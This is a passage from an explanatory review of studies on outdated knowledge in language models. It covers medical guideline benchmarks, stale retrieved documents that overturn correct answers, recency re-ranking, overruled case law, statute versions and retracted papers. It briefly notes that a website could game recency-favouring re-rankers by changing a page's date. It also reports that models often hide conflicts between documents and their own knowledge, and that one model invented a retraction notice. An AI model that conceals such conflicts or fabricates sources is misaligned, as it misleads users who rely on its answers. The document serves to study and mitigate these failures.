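Cochrane updates many of its reviews, so Vladika and colleagues could also look for conclusions that had changed. They found 512 and collected them in a second dataset, MedChangeQA. For instance, a 2011 review called for better studies of whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small, so the correct label changed from "not enough information" to "supported".

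Eight models each gave the outdated label for 32.0% to 40.6% of these questions. These rates are limited evidence of outdated knowledge, because a model choosing at random among the three labels ("supported", "refuted" and "not enough information") would pick the outdated one a third of the time. The models' explanations are stronger evidence. For example, when asked whether probiotics prevent a serious bowel disease in very premature babies, Mistral 24B answered yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review, although the 2023 update had concluded that large, high-quality trials were still needed.

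MedChangeQA can measure whether a model follows the latest review of the evidence, but not whether it knows what doctors should do, which depends on more than whether a treatment works. A review may also change before any guideline does. The labels don't distinguish levels of certainty, so "may reduce the risk" counts as "supported", just as a firm conclusion would.

*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more artificial benchmark, DriftMedQA. The researchers took 195 current recommendations, mostly on diabetes and HIV, and invented an "outdated" version of each, for example by changing an age limit from 60 to 70 or "may consider" to "should recommend". A model then turned the pairs into 4,290 patient scenarios, half with the real advice and half with the invented version.

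GPT-4o accepted the real advice in 90% of scenarios but rejected the invented version in only 39.5%. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the invented versions. The researchers control each change, so they can see exactly which details a model misses. But nobody published the invented guidelines, so a model that accepts one isn't recalling old advice and may just tend to agree with whatever text it is given.

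Giving the models current recommendations did not always help. Among pairs where Llama-3-8B accepted at least one version of the recommendation, the share where it accepted both rose from 45% to 70%. That share fell to 26% when the model was also trained to prefer the current advice. The training used the same 195 recommendations as the test, so the result doesn't show that a model would handle the next revision better.

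### Problems with the questions

Language models wrote the TempoMed-Bench questions, and some questions contain clues to the answer. In one about how a radiotherapy department should introduce an electronic safety checklist, the correct option is the longest of the four and repeats the phrase "out-of-tolerance alerts" from the scenario, so a careful reader could guess it without knowing the guideline. Such clues raise scores on the current version of the questions. They also lower scores on the older version, because the researchers changed only the year and the clues still point to the new advice.

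The answer to the obesity question is debatable too. The 2024 guideline requires evidence of excess fat "in addition to BMI", and the woman's BMI is below the Korean threshold. Under the guideline, clinical obesity can also exist regardless of BMI, which supports the official answer, but a doctor could reasonably hesitate.

Some of the guideline histories may also link documents that aren't versions of the same guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) rechecked the histories with GPT-5 and kept only clear revisions. This left 1,266 links between versions, down from at least 3,411 (one or more per history). They also excluded probable revisions and merged duplicates, so the missing links aren't all errors.

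TempoMed-Bench names the organization and year in every question, which makes the test easier than ordinary use. In *ViAdminShift*, a date in the question alone made some models switch from the old map to the new one. A patient who asks "am I obese?" without mentioning a guideline may therefore get outdated advice more often than the TempoMed-Bench results suggest.

Naming the organization in a test helps because two guidelines can disagree even when both are current. The Korean threshold for obesity is a BMI of 25, while the World Health Organization's usual adult threshold is 30. A model that uses 30 for a Korean patient may be following the wrong organization rather than an old version. A test that doesn't name a source would need to accept both answers or specify the country.

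### Newer models

The strongest model Guan and colleagues tested was GPT-5, which is no longer current. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,992 cancer cases, asking for each cancer's stage under current standards. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67.3% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and GPT-5.4 65.1%. The test doesn't separate outdated knowledge from other mistakes, so these scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's 70.69%.

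The study also measured the effect of an outdated answer key, a problem the ODI expects with its gov.uk questions. After the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current cancer guidelines, its accuracy on lung cancer cases rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on their new test but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on an older benchmark whose lung cancer answers were largely outdated.

Zeng and colleagues used a different task, giving each model an old recommendation with evidence from the revised guideline and asking for the updated advice. In 1,709 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in any of these clinical studies, recognized 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice for 91.6%, but it included every important part of the revision in only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B's rates were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%, respectively.

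GPT-5 judged these answers, and two surgeons checked 300 from Qwen3-4B. The surgeons rated 52.0% as complete, compared with GPT-5's 57.3%. Of the 144 answers the surgeons found incomplete, 61 were also clinically wrong.

Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% where the new guideline had added a recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of all cases with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely changed the share of complete answers.

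## Retrieved documents that no longer apply

Guidelines, laws and software change faster than developers can retrain models, so the usual remedy for outdated knowledge is retrieval, which often helps. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 questions about facts that typically change within days or weeks. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%.

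Document collections usually keep old versions alongside new ones, and search systems have trouble telling them apart because many look for passages close in meaning to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are about equally close to a question about the limit, so the search may return the old one and the model may repeat the old limit.

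### Correct answers overturned by an old document

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests whether an outdated document can mislead a model that already knows the current answer. The researchers collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each case has a question, the current answer, an answer that used to be correct, and a short document supporting each answer. The researchers based the documents on official sources that carry a date.

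They first asked each question without a document, then asked it again with the outdated one. Their main measure is:

Share overturned = correct answers that became wrong / all answers that were correct without a document

Suppose a model answers 60 of the 87 medical questions correctly on its own, and 20 of those answers become wrong after it sees the outdated document. The share of correct answers overturned is 20/60, or 33%. The other 27 questions are excluded because the document can't have caused those errors. An unclear answer counts as wrong.

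In one test on medical questions, a prompt that gave only a document's year and recommendation overturned 16 of 53 correct answers by Llama-3.1-8B (30%) and 19 of 51 by Qwen2.5-7B (37%). Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge raised the shares to 66% and 75%. Calling the document "most current" without that instruction raised Qwen's share to 61% but Llama's only to 34%.

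The next table shows the share overturned in each field. The prompts for the four open models called the document "most current" and told the model to follow it. The test of GPT-5.5 appears to have done the same.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
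| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own, but got 74 of them wrong when given the outdated document. Its ability to give the current advice unaided therefore did little to prevent these errors. Its results in the other fields are much less certain because they come from only 46 correct answers in law, 18 in software and 15 in platform policy. In software and policy, the rate at which it switched to a wrong answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 40%.

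These figures don't measure how often outdated documents mislead people in practice. The prompts described an old document as the most current one, so a model that followed it was arguably doing what the operator had asked. The 30% and 37% are better evidence of what models do by default, but they come from two small models released in 2024. Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so it is uncertain by 12 or 13 percentage points. The test also limited the model to a single one-line document, whereas a real search usually returns several pages, which may include the current version or mention that the rule has changed.

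Google researchers found a similar effect with full-length documents in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 630 patient cases about advice that had changed between the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work that doctors consult during their work. Without any document, seven Gemini models followed the current advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search raised that average by 4.6 percentage points and the updated edition raised it by 15.0, but the old edition lowered every model's score well below its score without a document. A Gemini model graded the answers, although its grades had matched doctors' ratings on 89% of cases in an earlier check.

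### Why distrusting documents is not the answer

Ahmed and colleagues also gave six open models the current documents for the 87 medical questions. Each model gave the current answer to at least 86 of them. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B had answered 36 questions incorrectly, and the current documents corrected 35 of those errors. Across the six models, they corrected 97 to 100% of errors. If a developer trained a model to ignore documents that contradict its own answers, the model would resist outdated advice but lose these corrections.

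Models haven't always followed documents this readily, as the earlier research summarized in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) shows. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to give the answer they had memorized. A 2024 study, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, attributed this to the crude substitutions, because models readily accepted contradictory passages that were coherent and convincing. Outdated documents are usually coherent and convincing too, because someone wrote them in good faith when they were true.

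How well a model knows its answer still affects whether it follows a document that contradicts it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting document 98.2% of the time when the whole exchange was in one message. When the exchange was spread over several turns, it followed the document 94.6% of the time for the answers it knew least well and 71.0% of the time for those it knew best.

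Some evidence suggests that current documents are also less effective than the 97 to 100% figure implies. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context was less likely to change models' answers about changeable or disputed facts than about other facts. Ahmed and colleagues explicitly instructed their models to follow the document, which probably made the corrections easier.

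A user may not notice that a document has changed a model's answer, because models often don't mention the conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, by giving them documents that supported wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the contradiction. Gemini and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning, which many chat services hide, than in their answers. The documents were false rather than outdated, but an old guideline would cause the same problem. The answer would agree with the guideline and give no sign that the model had information against it.

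A developer can look for such conflicts by asking the question both with and without the document. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong or out of date. The comparison doesn't show which, because the answers can also differ when the document is current and the model is outdated.

### The same document at two dates

In the main experiment, the outdated and current documents recommended different things, so the models might have found one recommendation more plausible for reasons unrelated to time. To isolate the effect of time, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 changes for which official sources state when the old advice stopped applying. They showed the model the old document twice and changed only the date on which it was supposed to answer. The old answer was right on the earlier date, but the new answer had replaced it by the later date.

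Each model's score is the share of old answers it gives at the earlier date minus the share it gives at the later one. A model that ignores the date scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If a model gives the old answer to 40 of the 50 questions at the earlier date and to 34 at the later one, it scores 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12.

| Model | Dates only | Sentence giving the end of validity | Table giving the end of validity |
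|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the larger models switched from the old answer to the new one in only 6 or 7 of the 50 cases. When a sentence or table in the prompt showed when the document had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 cases with either format. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

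The low scores in the first column may reflect missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning about dates. If a document is from 2015 and the question is from 2023, the model can work out that the advice is eight years old, but much advice of that age is still valid. To answer correctly, the model must also know when the advice changed, and Guan and colleagues found that GPT-5 rarely dated changes in clinical guidelines correctly. The explicit prompts include the date of the change, so the model only has to compare two dates, though the smaller models often failed to do this.

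The researchers also looked inside the two larger models to see how they make the comparison. They copied parts of the hidden states from a prompt with one date into an otherwise identical prompt with the other, and found components that shifted the answer. The same components affected ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so the models appear to use a general ability to compare values, which works once they have the right date.

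Asking a model whether a document is outdated is less reliable than telling it that the document is outdated. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled only one outdated document as superseded and was uncertain about 76. The labels didn't prevent wrong answers either. When a separate prompt told Llama to follow the document, it got wrong 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without one, although it had labelled all of those documents as superseded.

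### When search finds both versions

An outdated document does less harm if the model also sees the current one. For *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a large set of questions from facts that had changed on Wikipedia and tested models on 10,000 of them. Their prompts included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly when given one current passage and two irrelevant ones. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, accuracy fell to 81.1%, and the share of wrong or misleading answers rose from 4.3% to 14.1%. The effect of passage order varied by model. Llama-3.1-70B did better with the newest passage first (88.4% correct) than last (73.5%), while Qwen2.5-7B did better with it last (63.9%) than first (41.4%).

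Hu and colleagues found a smaller drop in accuracy with newer models. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of their questions correctly when they gave it only the current documents and 64.6% when they added outdated ones. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell by the same amount. Their questions differ from Ouyang and colleagues', so the newer models may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

Part of this resistance depends on correct dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of current and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Websites sometimes introduce such errors by republishing old articles under a new date. Irrelevant documents also made the task harder. When a page about a similar but different question is newer than the page with the answer, a model that relies on the latest page will choose the wrong one. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 55.6% with a mixture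 of outdated and irrelevant pages.

Ahmed and colleagues found much larger effects, but their models saw only the outdated document, so their findings are compatible with these results. The greatest danger is a search that misses the current version. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, models that found only outdated passages gave more wrong answers than models that found nothing useful, since the latter more often said they didn't know.

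### Ranking newer documents higher

Many systems search in two stages. A fast search collects candidates, and a slower program called a re-ranker puts the most useful ones first. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four documents closest in meaning to the question and scores each one:

Score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier advice

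Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. In a collection covering 2000 to 2025, a 2012 document has a recency of 0.48 and a 2024 document 0.96. If their similarities to the question are 0.80 and 0.72, the older one scores 0.64 and the newer one 0.84, so the newer one moves to the top.

The researchers tested this with one current and two outdated documents for each question. The table shows the share of correct answers overturned when all the dates were accurate.

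| Field and model | Ordinary search | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

Re-ranking reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but the share was still more than half, possibly because the formula gives little weight to small differences in age. In a collection covering 25 years, a document from 2024 gains only 0.02 over one from 2023, so the older one ranks above it if its similarity is more than 0.04 higher. Without dates, the improvement was at most 4 points, and one of the four results got slightly worse. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document.

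Giving recency more weight can also push pages with the current answer out of the top results. When Ouyang and colleagues' search engine lowered the scores of older pages, the share of searches with an outdated page in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a page containing the current answer also fell, from 87% to 70%.

The same trade-off appears in *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of re-rankers on passages from different versions of Wikipedia articles. Adding a recency score raised ranking quality on questions about changing facts from 62.4 to 77.8 out of 100, but lowered it on questions about stable facts from 60.9 to 40.3. An optimized instruction did better than the recency score on both, reaching 79.2 on changing facts and 59.4 on stable ones.

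An and colleagues also found that existing re-rankers tended to favor detailed but outdated passages. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models used as re-rankers favored passages with newer dates, but those dates were invented and unrelated to the passages' content. One passage moved 95 places in a list of 100. Re-rankers can therefore give dates too little weight when a fact has changed and too much when the date is irrelevant. A website could exploit this by changing only the date on a page.

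No formula based only on age can solve this, because different kinds of documents go out of date at different speeds. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses a recency score that halves every 14 days and makes up 30% of the total score by default. A three-year-old guideline that is still in force gets almost nothing for recency, so if its similarity to the question is 0.9, it scores 0.63. A news article from today with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.72 and ranks above it.

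### Recording when a document applies

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that document stores need to record when each document is valid and what replaced it, as well as when someone published it. Suppose a government raises the savings limit for a benefit. The store could hold these records:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Savings limit | 10,000 euros | 12,000 euros |
| Published | 4 March 2019 | 20 May 2024 |
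| Applies from | 1 April 2019 | 1 July 2024 |
| Applies until | 30 June 2024 | No end date yet |
| Replaced by | The 2024 rule | |

If someone asks about the limit on 10 June 2024, a system that prefers the newest document will give 12,000 euros, which is wrong because that limit doesn't take effect for another three weeks. A system that checks the validity dates will give 10,000. It will also choose the old rule for a dispute about a payment made in 2022.

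The system can use these dates to remove documents before the model sees them. This is safer than leaving the decision to a small model, since Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B often kept the old answer even when the prompt stated the end date. In *TimelyRAG* (2026), filtering with the correct time information raised a keyword search's retrieval score from 0.21 to 0.33, while re-ranking by GPT-4o-mini, which used the documents' text and dates, scored 0.19. The filter used information from the answer key, so its score shows what perfect records could achieve.

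The store must also update a rule's record when a replacement arrives, because the publisher usually doesn't know the end date when issuing the rule. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a system that does this automatically for simple facts. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the project", "uses" and "version 2". When a new value arrives for the same subject and relation, MemStrata applies a fixed procedure to retire the old one. In tests where the model had to answer, it gave the old value 15 to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and almost never with MemStrata. The company behind MemStrata ran the tests, which covered facts that fit this format well, such as software settings.

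The rule can fail when old information comes back, which is the subject of *When Old Facts Return* (2026). If someone adds a 2019 document to the store today, a system that goes by the date of entry will treat it as the latest. A safeguard that keeps retired values from returning would prevent this error, but it could also block a real return to an earlier value, for example after a new government reverses a reform.

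A revised clinical guideline may keep much of its old advice, so the document store needs validity dates for each recommendation. It also needs to record where the advice applies. The Gemini models did much worse when Bergamaschi and colleagues gave them the American edition for a case that took place elsewhere, or the reverse, even though both editions were current.

Some changes, such as the gradual overturning of a medical finding, have no date to record. Ahmed and colleagues could run their two-date experiment only on the 50 cases for which they had verified when the old advice stopped applying.

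## Overruled cases, amended statutes and retracted papers

Legal publishers track which court decisions later courts have rejected, and databases list the papers that journals have withdrawn. Most document stores lack this kind of status record. An assistant that doesn't consult the legal and scientific records can cite a source that has lost its authority through a later action by a court, legislature or journal. The answer can still pass most other checks, because the source exists, the quotation is exact and it supports the whole claim.

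### How a decision or statute stops applying

In the United States and other common-law countries, courts generally have to follow earlier decisions of higher courts. A court overrules a decision when it declares that courts should no longer follow it. In *Chevron* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that judges should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts applied this rule for 40 years, until the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Judges now have to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means.

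An answer that presents the *Chevron* rule as current law is outdated, but some citations to the case are still correct. The majority in *Loper Bright* said that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under the rule remain precedent, including *Chevron*'s own ruling on air pollution. Whether a case is still "good law" can therefore depend on the point it is cited for.

A German tenant who objected to a landlord's notice on grounds of hardship used to have to send a signed letter. Since an amendment took effect on 1 January 2025, an email has been enough.

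Lawyers check cases with a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and labels how each one treated it. The best-known American citators are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. Gao (2025) explains in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* that they are expensive because US courts issue thousands of decisions a day and publishers pay lawyers to analyze them. The labels range from "overruled" to "distinguished", which means that a court found the earlier case too different to apply, though it is still good law.

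### Real citations to dead law

In a 2026 study, Swidey measured how often models cite "dead law", meaning real cases that have lost their authority. Most warnings about AI in legal work concern invented cases. Grok-3, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave 805 citations in answer to the same legal questions, and 441 of these matched opinions in CourtListener, a free database. Swidey then used models from two developers to check later opinions citing each case for signs that a court had rejected it.

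This process identified 30 of the 441 citations (6.8%) as dead law, and the checking models disagreed about another 17. Claude Opus 4.7, tested on the same questions, had a dead-law rate of 6.1% and invented 0.5% of its citations. If both rates apply to roughly the same set of citations, a program that checks only for invented cases would miss more than 90% of that model's bad citations.

The 6.8% includes both overruled cases and cases that later courts had "otherwise negatively treated". It counts cases by their status, regardless of how the answers used them, so citing *Chevron* to explain its overruling would presumably have counted too. To validate the method, Swidey ran it on 64 Supreme Court decisions known to be overruled. The first stage caught 96.9% of them, and the full process caught or flagged all 64. Because the test included only overruled cases, it doesn't show how often the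 method wrongly flags cases that are still good law.

Swidey reports that models that invented fewer cases tended to cite dead law more often. Grok-3 invented no cases but had the highest dead-law rate, 7.9%. The lowest rate was 5.8%. With about 110 confirmed citations per model, that gap is two or three cases, so the relation could easily be due to chance.

Invented cases also remain common in some models. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations in a test with about 100 legal drafting prompts. Someone checking its work would need to look for invented cases as well as outdated ones.

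### Recognizing an overruling

Swidey's method works only if a model can recognize an overruling when it reads one. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions. Each pair consists of a decision and the case or cases that a majority of the Court explicitly stated it was overruling. The models received the full text of the overruling decision, typically about 17,600 words, so the test measures reading rather than memory.

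The researchers asked the models to name the overruled case and to say whether the later decision had overruled the earlier one. They also asked whether the earlier decision had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
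| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.9% | 11.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

The two best models failed in different ways when asked to confirm an overruling. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and wrongly denied the overruling five times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" three times and denied it 55 times. GPT-5 has the better score, but its errors are more dangerous because a lawyer who reads "unknown" will look further, while one who reads "no" may rely on an overruled case.

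GPT-5 named the overruled cases in 82% of the decisions since 1954 but in only 35% of those before 1882. The earliest group contains just 17 decisions, so its figure is imprecise. The researchers suggest that models have trouble with the vocabulary and citation style of older opinions.

Much of the difficulty may come from the length of the text. For the nonprofit Free Law Project, Gao gave older models only the six sentences before and after each citation, plus a definition of overruling and some examples. On about 1,000 records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than 90% of the overrulings, but at least a fifth of its warnings were false, since only Mistral Large had a precision above 80%. The task was also easier because software had already located the case in question.

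Models do less well at telling an overruling from milder criticism. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the paragraphs from 239 opinions that discussed an earlier case and asked them to classify how each opinion treated that case, using five categories. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79.1% of the time. It missed nine of the 30 opinions that treated the earlier case as invalid, which is too many for lawyers to use it instead of a citator.

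### Choosing the right version of a statute

The version of a statute that applies is usually the one in force when the events took place. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can get this wrong. The model may apply a replaced rule because the amendment came after its training cutoff, or it may apply the newest rule to events that an older version governs.

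Gemini 3 Pro wrote questions from dated versions of six German statutes, including the civil, criminal procedure and tax codes. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 questions and accepted 312. Of the accepted questions, 115 depend on amendments made after 1 November 2024, 113 require an older version of one provision, and 84 require several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

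In one question, set in March 2017, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 lets the police order such samples themselves. The question gives the date but doesn't mention that the law has changed.

The models answered in four settings:

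- No documents: the model relied on memory.
- Web search: the model used pages found online.
- Dated statutes, found by meaning: software read the date in the question and removed every version not in force on that day. It then retrieved the six passages closest in meaning to the question, with the provisions they came from.
- Dated statutes, found by contents: the software applied the same date filter, but the model chose provisions from the statute's table of contents.

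The table shows how often answers reached the right conclusion on questions about a single provision. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

| Questions and model | No documents | Web search | Dated, by meaning | Dated, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Recent amendment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
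| Older version, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Older version, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Older version, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |

The scores in the first column overstate the quality of the answers. Many questions are only about whether something was lawful, so a model can guess the right conclusion. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion in 40% of cases without documents, but none of its answers had fully correct legal reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions. This was arguably correct, because it was told to rely only on legal texts in the prompt and there were none. That instruction also means this setting may understate what the models know.

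The date filter keeps the model from seeing the wrong version of a law, whereas web search tends to return the current text even when the question concerns an earlier year. With web search, models scored 20 to 24 points higher on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones, but the gap was small in the other settings. Removing the filter in a further test lowered accuracy substantially. The two ways of finding provisions did about equally well, so getting the date right seems to matter more than the search technique.

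The comparison somewhat favors the filtered systems. They searched the database that supplied the questions, so the right text was always available to them, while the open web may not contain every old version.

Models can also favor newer law when they have learned both versions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued after the country's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Nine models received the facts and named the provisions that applied. A model's score is the number of provisions it named in the right version, divided by the number named by the model, the court or both. A model that named the same three provisions as the court, but one in the wrong version, would score 2/3.

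All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old statutes. Yet they correctly identified which statute a provision came from 88 to 100% of the time. Hints about how the law applies over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old cases from about 0.14 to about 0.50, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from under 0.03 to between 0.10 and 0.15. The models therefore had much of the knowledge they needed but didn't use it unprompted.

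The opposite happened with Vietnam's administrative map, where models kept giving the old version. The amount of training text on each version could explain both results, because the Civil Code had been in force for years when these models were trained, while the Vietnamese reform was recent.

The Chinese cases also show a limit of filtering by date. A court in 2023 may have to decide a dispute about a guarantee signed in 2016, and a program that filters by the wrong date will retrieve the wrong statute. The new code also applies to some earlier events, for example where the old law had a gap, so a system needs the transitional rules as well as the dates.

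### Retracted papers that models treat as sound

Science has a simpler version of this problem, because a retraction usually applies to the whole paper. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Most had been retracted, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern from the journal or criticism elsewhere. The model assessed each paper's quality 30 times from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers had an average rating between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

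The model's training cutoff explains little of this, since only eight of the papers first attracted serious concerns after that date. But the team didn't ask the model about retractions "because that's not what a user would do", Thelwall told Khedkar in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. The team also accidentally submitted two further papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. These scored 1.01 and 1.13 out of 4, so the model did react to a retraction when the notice was in its input.

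The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. The model called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research in about two-thirds of its replies, and false in 1.1%. Some of the endorsements may be right, since other studies can support a retracted paper's conclusion. But the model also endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

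In a follow-up study, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers from the same collection and asked whether each had been retracted. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. GPT-OSS 120B recognized 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. The models' explanation for a "no" was often that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they relied only on the text they were given.

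When a model did say that a paper was retracted, it usually gave the wrong reason. The models rarely said this about sound papers, with 55 false claims among about 49,000 usable answers (0.11%). For one of these claims, the model invented a complete retraction notice, including a journal, a list of plagiarized sources and a statement from the editor.

Even that low error rate would be a problem in ordinary use because retractions are rare. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) suggests that roughly 0.2% of the papers in a broad search would be retracted, or 20 out of 10,000. A model that recognizes 18% of retractions would find about four of those 20 and wrongly flag about 11 sound papers. The real result would probably be worse, since the retractions tested were famous ones.

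Chatbots seem more likely to mislabel valid papers as retracted when the author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a study in which 21 chatbots checked papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and by other people named J. Boldt. The chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also labelled almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the namesakes' papers. They apparently associated Boldt with suspect work in general rather than with the specific papers that journals had withdrawn.

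### Tools that can search

Search doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, May 2026) tested nine free tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it was retracted and why. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it included in an overview or list without a warning.

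| Tool | All five answers right | Included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are made for researchers, who might expect them to do best. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on databases that don't update often enough to include new retractions. The second column is hard to interpret as a sign of caution, because a tool that never found the paper counts as having left it out.

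With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. The tests ran from June to September 2025 on free versions, so the results are weak evidence about paid products or today's models. They do show that a tool can have access to the literature without checking a paper's status.

### Looking up a paper's status

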